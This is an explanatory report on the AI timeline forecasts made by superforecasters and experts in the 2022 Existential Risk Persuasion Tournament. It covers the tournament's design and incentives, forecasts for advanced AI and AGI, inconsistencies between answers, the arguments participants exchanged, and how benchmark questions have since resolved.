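# AI timeline forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and how they have resolved

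## The tournament, its forecasters and its AI questions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Before 2022, most published timelines came from surveys of machine-learning researchers, models built by individual analysts, or online prediction sites. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), by contrast, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from June to October 2022, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Many of their forecasts concerned AI, covering when an advanced system would exist, how much computation and money developers would put into training, and how well models would do on standard tests. Several of those questions now have answers.

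The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament. The institute's leaders are Josh Rosenberg, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Tetlock's earlier Good Judgment Project had identified superforecasters, generalists who were unusually accurate on short-range questions such as who would win a foreign election or how the price of gold would change. Just over half of the XPT's participants were superforecasters. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate, or long-run risk in general.

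Karger explained the motive for the tournament in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and people were widely citing its table of risks facing humanity, although the estimates were Ord's alone. COVID-19 had arrived at about the same time, and some people were saying they had seen it coming. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic record of what many experts believed about such risks, but found only scattered estimates whose definitions differed too much to allow comparison. The team therefore spent about six months writing its own definitions, including one of an AI-caused catastrophe that took about three pages.

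The tournament paired generalists with specialists as a hedge. Superforecasters had a measured record, but it was on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two. Specialists knew the subject but had no comparable record. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that one might trust the superforecasters in ordinary times and the specialists in a field that was changing fast. In 2022 it was unclear which case applied to AI. FRI also wanted to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the next eighty.

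That second aim accounts for much of the AI material. In a March 2022 design paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year's test scores can be resolved cleanly but may reveal little about the distant future. A question about 2100 matters a great deal but resolves too late for anyone to learn from the answer. They proposed asking both kinds, with the short-range questions serving as early-warning indicators. Each indicator should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other indicators, so that it adds new information.

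### Four stages

Each participant first gave forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, where they debated on an online platform and revised their forecasts. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher could be debating AI with people who studied nuclear weapons or pathogens.

In the third stage, which Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also describes, FRI merged each superforecaster team with a team of experts, and everyone discussed the questions and forecast again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. Teams wrote up their discussions as they went. Williams, in a post written with FRI, describes shared pages where a team set out the strongest argument for its median forecast, the reasons for higher and lower figures,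 and the main points of disagreement. Karger estimates that participants wrote more than five million words.

The two groups therefore met only in the third stage of four. One participant later recalled that forecasters had been working for months by then, and that FRI no longer required activity on the forum, as it had during the first team stage. There were no compulsory video calls, and nobody guided pairs who disagreed towards the source of their disagreement. This is a real weakness in a persuasion tournament, and Karger has said that he would structure the debate more tightly another time.

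### How people forecast, and what they earned

Forecasters gave probabilities for questions about events, usually one for each of several dates, and percentiles for questions about quantities or years. For example, a forecaster whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a milestone are 2030, 2050 and 2100 thinks there is a 5% chance that it comes before 2030, a 50% chance that it comes before 2050, and a 5% chance that it comes after 2100. Her 90% interval runs from 2030 to 2100.

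FRI summarised each group's forecasts by taking the median at each percentile. The "5%" year for superforecasters, for example, is the middle one of all the 5% years they gave. These medians show how uncertain a typical member was, not how widely the members disagreed. Extreme answers have little effect on a median. If five people put a milestone at 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2050, and it stays there if the last of them changes 2200 to 3000. But in a group that small, the median can change a lot when one person leaves. Without the person who said 2035, it would be 2060.

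The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, advertised payments of $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. For the short-range questions, FRI held grant money in escrow and promised to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030.

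Those bonuses used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what she believes. The most common example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). If she believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

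Such a bonus cannot work for questions about 2100, because few people will change their behaviour for a payment they are unlikely to live to collect. FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group will forecast. On the long-run questions about existential risk, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what superforecasters and experts in the field would say. They could earn money only for those two predictions, not for their own forecast.

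Suppose a participant believes that some catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening by 2100, and records that forecast. She then predicts that the median forecast will be 10% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. The actual medians are 12% and 40%. Under a squared-error penalty (chosen here for illustration), she loses (0.10 − 0.12)² = 0.0004 on the first prediction and (0.25 − 0.40)² = 0.0225 on the second. FRI can pay her based on these penalties within days.

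That calculation doesn't depend on what happens by 2100. The argument for the method comes from game theory. If every member of a careful group expects the others to study the question and answer honestly, each member can best predict the group by doing the same. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, because no one gains by doing something else. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that other equilibria exist, such as collusion or a shared lazy guess, and that the contest rules have to make these impractical. The choice of target group also matters, because someone paid to predict a random passer-by's answer to a hard question might sensibly answer 50%.

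Some experimental evidence supports rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a study in which 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500, answered short-range questions. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another earned money for accuracy against real outcomes, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. It is unknown whether this result carries over to questions eighty years out. It is least reassuring when two groups have firm reasons for disagreeing, because a participant can then earn full marks by predicting a view she considers wrong.

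It is unclear how far the incentives applied to the published AI timelines. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar lists incentives among the features that set the XPT apart from other forecasts, and names reciprocal scoring as the method for long-run questions. Karger describes narrower incentives. Participants earned nothing for their own beliefs on the existential risk questions, and FRI's main report mostly uses those beliefs. If FRI handled the long-run AI questions in the same way, the dates people quote from the XPT are participants' considered opinions, for which they were not paid, although they earned money for other parts of the tournament.

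### Who took part

About 500 people applied. FRI had written to academic departments, AI companies and organisations working on existential risk, and had advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. They chose 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 generalists in long-run risk, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. AI had the largest share because FRI was asking more questions about AI. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. Hadshar and some of FRI's posts give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the breakdown by field adds up to 80 experts, which agrees with Williams.

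In this report, "domain experts" on an AI question are the participants chosen for their expertise in AI, while "all experts" means everyone who was not a superforecaster, including the climate scientists.

None of these groups is a random sample. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on an unusual project. They were probably younger than the word "expert" suggests, and many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a leading danger. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Such an expert sample might well expect advanced AI sooner than the field at large,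 though the recruitment data cannot show whether it did. Karger contrasts the XPT with the surveys by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, which start from a defined list of computer science authors, so readers know which population the respondents came from.

Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three of them told Karger they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and didn't expect to enjoy the work. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts declined because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. If he is right about both groups, the tournament lost people from both ends of the debate.

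During the tournament, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, which makes it harder to measure how far debate moved the groups. The dropouts and the long list of questions also meant that particular questions received fewer answers. Every participant had to answer the core questions on existential risk, plus a random subset of 45 others, and could answer more if they wished, but most did not answer everything. Karger now thinks FRI should have asked fewer questions.

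Few participants answered the AI timeline questions. Of the 32 AI experts, nine gave a date for advanced AI. Five answered the question about whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, so their median is a single person's forecast. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do the broad range of things humans can. Including all experts raises the count to 23 or 24 for advanced AI and to between 12 and 15 for the Bostrom question, but it adds people who study other subjects. More superforecasters answered, with 32 to 34 giving forecasts on advanced AI and 27 to 32 on Bostrom, but that is still not much more than a third of them.

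FRI ran an unpaid closing survey between November 2022 and February 2023. It drew a better response, with 78 superforecasters and up to 59 experts, 23 of them in AI, answering its questions about AGI. However, it had a different weakness, because it offered no incentives and no discussion.

### The AI questions

Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172, apparently because it treats each date within a question as a separate item. The ones that bear most directly on AI progress are these:

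| Question | What forecasters had to predict | Form of answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI date | When the first single AI system to pass four named tests will be publicly known | A year |
| Bostrom question | Whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 | A probability for each date |
| Largest training run | How much computation the largest AI experiment will use, with 2024 among the dates | A quantity |
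| Spending | How many dollars that experiment will cost, with 2024 among the dates | A quantity |
| Price of computation | How cheap computing power will become | A quantity |
| ImageNet efficiency | How much less computation it will take to train a model to classify ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs | A quantity |
| MATH | How well AI will do on a set of competition mathematics problems | A score |
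| MMLU | How well AI will do on multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects | A score |
| QuALITY | How well AI will do on reading-comprehension questions about long texts | A score |
| Olympiad gold | When AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students | A year |

The advanced AI question, number 44 on FRI's list, needs the closest reading, because the phrase "advanced AI" suggests something grander than the criteria require. One unified system has to meet all four:

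- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges are actively trying to expose the machine.
- It answers questions with high competency across diverse fields of expertise.
- It shows high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play or less.

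The last of these, the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, is unlike the others. It was famous among researchers because a player must make long sequences of correct moves before scoring any points, which defeats programs that learn from frequent rewards. A system could be superb at conversation, exams and code and still fail to meet the question's requirements because nobody had trained it on the game. Nothing in the list involves jobs, wages or economic growth, so a forecaster could consistently expect a system that meets the requirements fairly soon and a transformed economy much later.

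Question 51 relies on the judgment of the philosopher Nick Bostrom rather than on a test. This avoids the risk that a machine passes a test while plainly lacking general intelligence. It also means forecasters must predict how demanding Bostrom's standard will be and how willing he will be to say publicly that a machine has met it.

Answers to the questions on training runs, spending, prices and efficiency can serve as some of the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. The model estimates when the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will become attainable. Hadshar used the superforecasters' answers as inputs to derive a timeline that they had never stated.

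FRI also asked about the wider effects of AI. Forecasters predicted when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human help, and whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Other questions covered US spending on computer research, the share of software and information services in US output, and labour force participation in rich countries.

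Some of the questions were due to resolve at the end of 2024. The International Mathematical Olympiad question resolved in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had also scored the three benchmark questions. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### AI when forecasting closed

Forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and more than four months before it released GPT-4. GPT-3, the best-known large language model at the time, had been open to developers for two years, but most people had never talked to a large language model. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had drawn more public attention that year.

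XPT teams wrote that language models were impressive and that vision, speech and robotics were progressing. Some pointed to Gato, a DeepMind system from May 2022 in which one network could caption images, chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. But the teams had not yet seen AI become a mass product, or the investment that followed. The closing survey spanned ChatGPT's release, so some participants may have completed it before the release and others up to three months after.

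## When superforecasters and experts expected advanced AI

When forecasting closed in October 2022, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median expert expected it in 2046. Both groups were predicting when a single system would be publicly known to pass four tests: adversarial conversation, wide-ranging questions, interview-level programming and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

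Hadshar gives each group's median at three points:

| Group | Number answering | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| Domain experts (AI) | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

The typical expert gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, and the typical superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2060. Each date lies well inside the other group's 90% range. A straight line between the superforecasters' 5% and 50% years puts their probability for 2046 at about 25%, and the same method puts the experts' probability for 2060 at a little over 60%. These estimates are rough because people's beliefs don't follow a straight line, but they suggest that both groups were very unsure and that the experts leaned towards earlier dates.

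The typical expert saw a 5% chance of such a system before 2029, then little more than six years away, while the typical superforecaster saw a 5% chance by 2035.

The late ends of the ranges deserve less weight because forecasters had to answer with a year and had no clear way to answer "never". One team wrote that its highest forecast was that nobody would ever build such a system, since the chance of human extinction by distant dates was above 5%. A forecaster who believes that cannot name a year by which the system is 95% likely to exist.

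The AI experts' median comes from only nine people, but the other experts' answers lend it some support. Adding 14 or 15 people from other fields left the median at 2046, so their answers must have split about evenly around that year. Specialising in AI therefore made little difference to the median date, and the main gap was between superforecasters and everyone else.

### The Bostrom question

For the question about Nick Bostrom, FRI fixed the dates and had participants supply the probabilities. These are the median chances that he will have affirmed the existence of AGI:

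| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts (AI) | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The domain experts' probability is nine times the superforecasters' for 2030, a little over twice for 2050, and less than 1.2 times for 2100. The gap in percentage points is largest for 2050, at 25.5 points, compared with 8 for 2030 and about 12 for 2100. Both groups thought it likely that Bostrom would affirm AGI this century, and they disagreed mainly about how soon.

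The superforecasters and domain experts disagreed mainly about the years before 2050, and their forecasts for the first eight years differed by a factor of nine. Their forecasts for the second half of the century were closer. If Bostrom has not affirmed that AGI exists by 2050, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 68% that he will by 2100 (54.3 points out of the remaining 79.5), and the domain experts' figures imply about 76% (41 out of 54). The superforecasters left a 25% chance that he would not do so by 2100, about twice the domain experts' 13%.

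The ninefold gap between superforecasters and domain experts for 2030 depends on one person's forecast, because the domain experts' median is the middle of only five answers. The median for all experts is 3%, three times the superforecasters' median. For 2050 and 2100, the medians for domain experts and all experts are nearly the same, so the gap with superforecasters depends less on those five people.

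Opinions also varied widely around the medians. One team recorded an argument for forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050. Another recorded an argument for close to 0% by 2030, 15–40% by 2050 and about 70% by 2100.

Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the superforecasters' 50% date for the Bostrom question at about 2077, some 17 years after their date for advanced AI. The domain experts' date is about 2055, nine years after their date for advanced AI. Both groups may have expected Bostrom to demand more than the four tests, but FRI also asked the two questions in different forms, which can change the answers a great deal.

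AI Impacts found that machine-learning researchers gave different timelines depending on how it phrased the question. Its survey, described by Grace (2022) in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* while the XPT was under way, covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a set probability gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 29 years. For those asked for the probability of HLMI within a set number of years, the combined forecast reached 50% at 46 years. The 2016 survey had shown the same effect.

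That 17-year difference is larger than the gap between superforecasters and experts on advanced AI. FRI asked for years in the advanced AI question and for probabilities in the Bostrom question. If XPT participants reacted to the format as the researchers did, that alone would make the Bostrom dates later. The question format cannot explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, because both groups answered each question in the same form.

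### The closing survey

In its closing survey, FRI asked participants about AI's effects on the economy, which neither earlier question covers. It used two definitions and a deadline of 2070. AGI meant "any scenario in which cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or one in which AI brings about an equally profound transformation. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output, after inflation, is more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier full year. Comparing with the highest earlier year rather than the previous one rules out most rebounds from a slump. This standard is very demanding, since world output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. At 15% a year, it would double in five years.

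The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI a 3.75% chance. Here are those answers beside the tournament forecasts, with the first two rows estimated for 2070 by drawing straight lines between the published points:

| Event by 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts (AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One system passes the four tests (estimate) | about 58% | about 71% | about 70% |
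| Bostrom affirms AGI (estimate) | about 42% | about 61% | about 62% |
| AGI, as the closing survey defined it | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI: growth above 15% in a year | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the same year range from above 50% to under 4%, depending on how advanced AI is defined. Much of that range is reasonable, since passing the four tests requires far less of a machine than replacing plumbers, nurses and managers cheaply. But a newspaper could accurately report either that superforecasters expect advanced AI by 2060 or that they think AGI is unlikely by 2070.

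The last two rows also show that the groups disagreed about more than dates. The superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI is less than a third of their median for AGI, while the domain experts' is three-quarters of theirs. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the difference is large. Most superforecasters seem to have thought that AI could replace human labour without producing explosive growth, at least by 2070. The domain experts thought the two were more likely to go together.

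Definitions may not account for the whole drop from the tournament to the survey. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, while the survey's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Domain experts' forecasts fell more steeply, from 46% by 2050 to 20% by 2070. Each pair of forecasts is consistent if Bostrom announces AGI decades before AI can do everyone's job cheaply, and some participants may have expected that. But the respondents also differed, because the unpaid survey drew far more superforecasters and experts than the Bostrom question had.

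### Answers that contradict each other

In other places the answers conflict in ways that no difference of definition can repair. As well as asking about transformative AI by 2070, FRI asked in the same survey whether world output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. The threshold is identical, so anything that satisfies the 2070 question also satisfies the 2100 one, and the chance by 2100 must be at least as high. All three groups gave a lower figure:

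| Growth above 15% in a year (closing survey) | By 2070, described as transformative AI | By 2100, described as growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.75% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts (AI) | 15% | 5% |

Taking medians cannot produce this reversal on its own, because if every respondent had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the medians would have kept that order. Of 23 domain experts, at least 12 must have given a probability of 15% or more for 2070, and at least 12 must have given 5% or less for 2100. If the same 23 people answered both questions, at least one must have done both. The label is a plausible cause, because people who read "transformative AI" may think about AI, while people who read a question about growth may think about two centuries of economic statistics, in which growth is never close to 15%.

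Hadshar reports another mismatch. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years (by the end of 2072), yet only about 26% gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more. Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. Two extra years can hardly explain differences of 12 and 25 percentage points. More likely, some people who agreed with the statement meant that AGI was a serious possibility, or had a looser idea of AGI in mind.

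The growth question also shows how fragile the expert figures are. FRI had already asked it in the tournament, where five AI experts gave a median of 25% for growth above 15% by 2100. In the survey, 23 AI experts, including those five, gave 5%. The figure for all experts also fell, from 16.9% among the ten who answered both times to 10% among 58. The superforecasters' figure barely changed, from 2.75% among 34 people in the tournament to 3% among 78 in the survey.

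Chance could have produced the fall among AI experts. If six of the 23 believed the probability was 25% or more, five people picked at random from the 23 would have a median of at least 25% about 9% of the time. But some of the five may have chosen the question because they were particularly interested in explosive growth. They may also have changed their minds after the tournament, or answered the unpaid survey more casually. The medians are not enough to tell which of these happened.

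The apparent size of the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters depends on the source and the question. In the tournament, AI experts thought explosive growth by 2100 was nine times as likely as superforecasters did. In the survey, they thought it was less than twice as likely, but they thought transformative AI by 2070 was four times as likely.

No single number from the XPT can therefore serve as a group's timeline. Each number depends on who answered and how the question was worded, and changing either could move it by decades or by a factor of several. Forecasts such as "2060" and "13% by 2070" mean little without the criteria attached to them, which were four tests for the first and a definition of AGI for the second. Comparing groups on the same question is safer than comparing answers across questions. The superforecasters' median was a later date or a lower probability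 than both expert medians on each of these questions, although the size of the gap varied greatly.

### Dates and the disagreement about risk

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than generalists, especially about long-run threats from AI. The two groups may have disagreed about the danger because they had different expectations of when powerful AI would arrive. A superforecaster who expects it late in the century would expect it to have less time to do harm before 2100.

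In the closing survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arise by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 1% and the median AI expert 6%, as Hadshar reports in a companion post on AI risk. Without that assumption, the same respondents' tournament forecasts for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225% and 2%. The assumption reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about nine to six. The comparison is imperfect because the survey question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, but it suggests that different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement about risk.

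### Other timelines in late 2022

The superforecasters' dates were late by the standards of the time. On the day XPT forecasting closed, the community on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who signs up, gave even odds of "weak AGI" by 2028 and "strong AGI" by 2040. The XPT's four tests are harder than the weak version and easier than the strong one, so a Metaculus date for them would probably have fallen between those years. Even the XPT's AI experts gave a later date, 2046.

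One XPT team noted that Metaculus's date for weak AGI had moved six years closer during 2022, and its date for full AGI had moved 15 years closer within months. Some participants took this as a reason to shorten their own timelines, while others thought the Metaculus community was too optimistic about AI.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had recently moved in the same direction. In 2020 she gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Her August 2022 post, *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, moved that date up to 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. Her definition of transformative AI had no growth threshold, but her 50% by 2040 is still far above the superforecasters' 3.75% by 2070. That gap is much larger than a comparison of her 2040 with their 2060 would suggest.

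Some skilled forecasters expected advanced AI sooner than the XPT superforecasters did. In January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Samotsvety, a small group with strong records in forecasting competitions, estimated when an AI system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. The group gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The XPT superforecasters gave their four-test system less than a 5% chance by 2030. For 2100, Samotsvety's 81% is close to the superforecasters' 75% on the Bostrom question, so here too most of the disagreement was about the next few decades.

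Surveys of machine-learning researchers produced dates similar to the superforecasters', but for machines that beat human workers at every task, which is much harder than passing the XPT's four tests. Grace reported even odds of HLMI by 2059, against 2061 in the 2016 survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues reported 2060 from researchers they had surveyed in 2019, and a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had produced 2068. The researchers would presumably have expected a system that passes the XPT's tests to come earlier. A superforecaster who gave 2060 for passing those tests was therefore more sceptical than a researcher who gave the same year for HLMI.

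The comparison is inexact partly because AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, whereas XPT forecasters had to allow for wars and catastrophes, which pushes their dates later. It is also unclear which definitions are more demanding. Cotra treats HLMI as a higher bar than transformative AI, since machines can transform an economy by working alongside people without outdoing them at everything. XPT participants, who were given a growth threshold instead of her looser definition of transformative AI, reversed that order and thought AI that replaces human labour was more likely than 15% growth.

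*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the researchers' median date in a 2023 survey as 2047, twelve years earlier than the figure from 2022. The XPT's experts had chosen a year close to 2047 for their easier milestone before ChatGPT existed.

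## The arguments exchanged and how far forecasts moved

Hadshar collected what the XPT teams wrote about AI timelines. Forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones mostly looked at the same models and published forecasts. They disagreed about how much weight to give a few years of fast progress after decades of disappointment.

### The case for earlier dates

Participants with short timelines relied mainly on what language models had recently learned to do. One team reasoned that if the models kept improving as fast as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and as rumours suggested they would with GPT-4, one of them might pass the adversarial Turing test within a decade. A few of that team's members gave median dates for advanced AI less than ten years away. Another team pointed out that computer scientists had often named a task that seemed impossible for a machine, then built one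 that did it ten or twenty years later. It thought machines might likewise pass the four tests, perhaps by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Continued improvement depended largely on whether the scaling hypothesis was true. The hypothesis is that developers can reach AGI by training larger versions of existing systems on more data, without any new theoretical breakthrough. Its supporters drew on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers increase its size, training data and computation. These laws do not specify which skills a model will have at a given size, so forecasters have to guess.

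One team wrote that the hypothesis had recently gained support, which made short timelines more credible. Another warned that most of its own members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". That team thought more computation and data probably could not overcome some obstacles, but that developers would not have to overcome all of them for Bostrom to affirm AGI this century.

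Other participants relied on people who had studied the question for longer. One team argued that Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community had put a lot of work into their dates, and that anyone without a strong counterargument should defer to them somewhat. It also quoted estimates from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100.

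Karnofsky's 50% date is the same as the superforecasters' median for passing the four tests, a much easier milestone. The forecasts he summarized varied widely with the method. Cotra's biological anchors gave about 80% by 2100, while semi-informative priors, which draw on how long other ambitious research goals have taken, gave 20%.

A few arguments depended on outside events. Some participants thought quantum computers might greatly increase the computation available for training, and one team noted that a war could set off an AI arms race or halt progress.

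### The case for later dates

Several teams recorded doubts that scaling would be enough. Some participants thought deep learning, the method behind all the recent models, had limits that more computation and data would not remove, and one team's summary called current research a dead end for AGI. Another team argued that earlier machine learning methods had also produced rapid gains before reaching their limits. In its view, such progress follows an S-shaped curve, and nobody can tell from the steep part alone where the curve will flatten.

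Some participants had a related worry about scarce data. Models did well where they had large sets of reliable examples to learn from, but most human behaviour is not recorded digitally, so most problems would have no training data. Other participants expected the work to get harder towards the end. They cited driverless cars, where developers seemed to have done the first 90% of the job with about 10% of the effort.

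Another reason for late dates was that the advanced AI question requires a single system to pass all four tests. Suppose a forecaster gives a system an 80% chance of passing each test by some year. If the tests were independent, its chance of passing all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The actual chance is higher, because an advance that helps with one test will often help with another, but it cannot exceed 80%. One team expected the question-answering and programming tests to be passed first and thought it would be much harder for one system to pass all four.

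Participants also doubted that anyone would try to build a system with exactly those four abilities, because no developer had a reason to. One team therefore expected the abilities to appear together only as a by-product of something much more capable, whose developers might not bother to show that it could learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The team acknowledged that DeepMind's Gato had already shown that one system could handle very different tasks. Sceptics could cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems were still highly specialised.

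Many of the sceptical arguments were about forecasters rather than the technology. Teams wrote that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 had mostly come too early, and that experts tend to be optimistic about their own field. One team reasoned that the XPT's four tests were easier than the Metaculus definition of AGI, for which the community's median was then 2043, so the community would presumably have chosen an earlier year for the XPT question. The team still thought that the community underestimated how hard it would be to combine the required abilities.

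That suspicion has some basis. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a later review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that Metaculus forecasts on AI seem to come from people who are unusually interested in the subject. But the same could be true of many of the XPT's experts.

The remaining arguments were about possible interruptions. Participants mentioned recessions, legislation, deliberate slowdowns, and attacks on AI systems through poisoned training data or sabotaged server farms. One suggested that we might be living in a simulation whose operators would prevent us from building AGI. These arguments matter most for distant dates, because the chance of at least one serious interruption grows over the decades, but they do little to explain why someone would choose 2060 over 2046.

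### Which arguments events have tested

AI systems later beat expectations on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had underestimated the systems' performance more than the AI experts had.

Those results are evidence against discounting AI forecasts on the grounds that they are usually too optimistic. Applying that discount in 2022 made forecasts for the next three years less accurate. However, the results test only the forecasts of XPT participants over a short period. They do not restore the credibility of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they cannot show whether the Metaculus dates for AGI were right.

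The arguments about scarce data and missing breakthroughs have done badly as forecasts of the period to 2025, since neither problem stopped scores from rising faster than participants expected. It is harder to say whether sceptics were wrong that breakthroughs were needed. After 2022, besides increasing size, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Sceptics could fairly call that one of the breakthroughs they had said were necessary, in which case their mistake was about how long it would take to arrive.

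Benchmark results give less information about combining abilities, because a system can do very well on exams and mathematics without learning an Atari game. They give no information about whether a developer will choose to run that test. The driverless-car argument is also hard to test with benchmarks, because it concerns the last and most awkward part of a task, which exam questions may leave out.

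### How the spread of forecasts changed

Hadshar measures movement on the timeline questions by the change in standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between individual forecasts and their average:

| Change in standard deviation over the tournament | Superforecasters | Domain experts (AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI date | −38% | +35% |
| Bostrom question | −42% | +207% |

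On both questions, the superforecasters' answers drew closer together while the AI experts' answers spread out. Only nine experts answered the question about advanced AI and only five answered the one about Bostrom, too few to conclude that debate divided them.

A single forecaster's change of mind can sharply raise the standard deviation without moving the median. Suppose five experts give a 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The median is 46%, and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. The last expert then sees an impressive new model and moves from 52% to 75%, while the other four change nothing. The standard deviation rises to about 12.5 points, an increase of 212%, but the median stays at 46%.

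One extreme answer can account for most of the standard deviation even in a much larger group. The superforecasters' forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2030 had a median of 0.0001% and a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. When a reader asked about these forecasts in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, Molly Hickman of FRI replied that the standard deviation was "a little misleading" for such a lopsided distribution, and that one superforecaster had initially answered 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points even if everyone else had answered zero.

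Dates have the same problem because they have no upper limit. A superforecaster who moves their forecast from 2500 to 2150 greatly reduces the group's standard deviation without changing its median. The falls of 38% and 42% therefore do not show that most superforecasters came closer together, though they may have.

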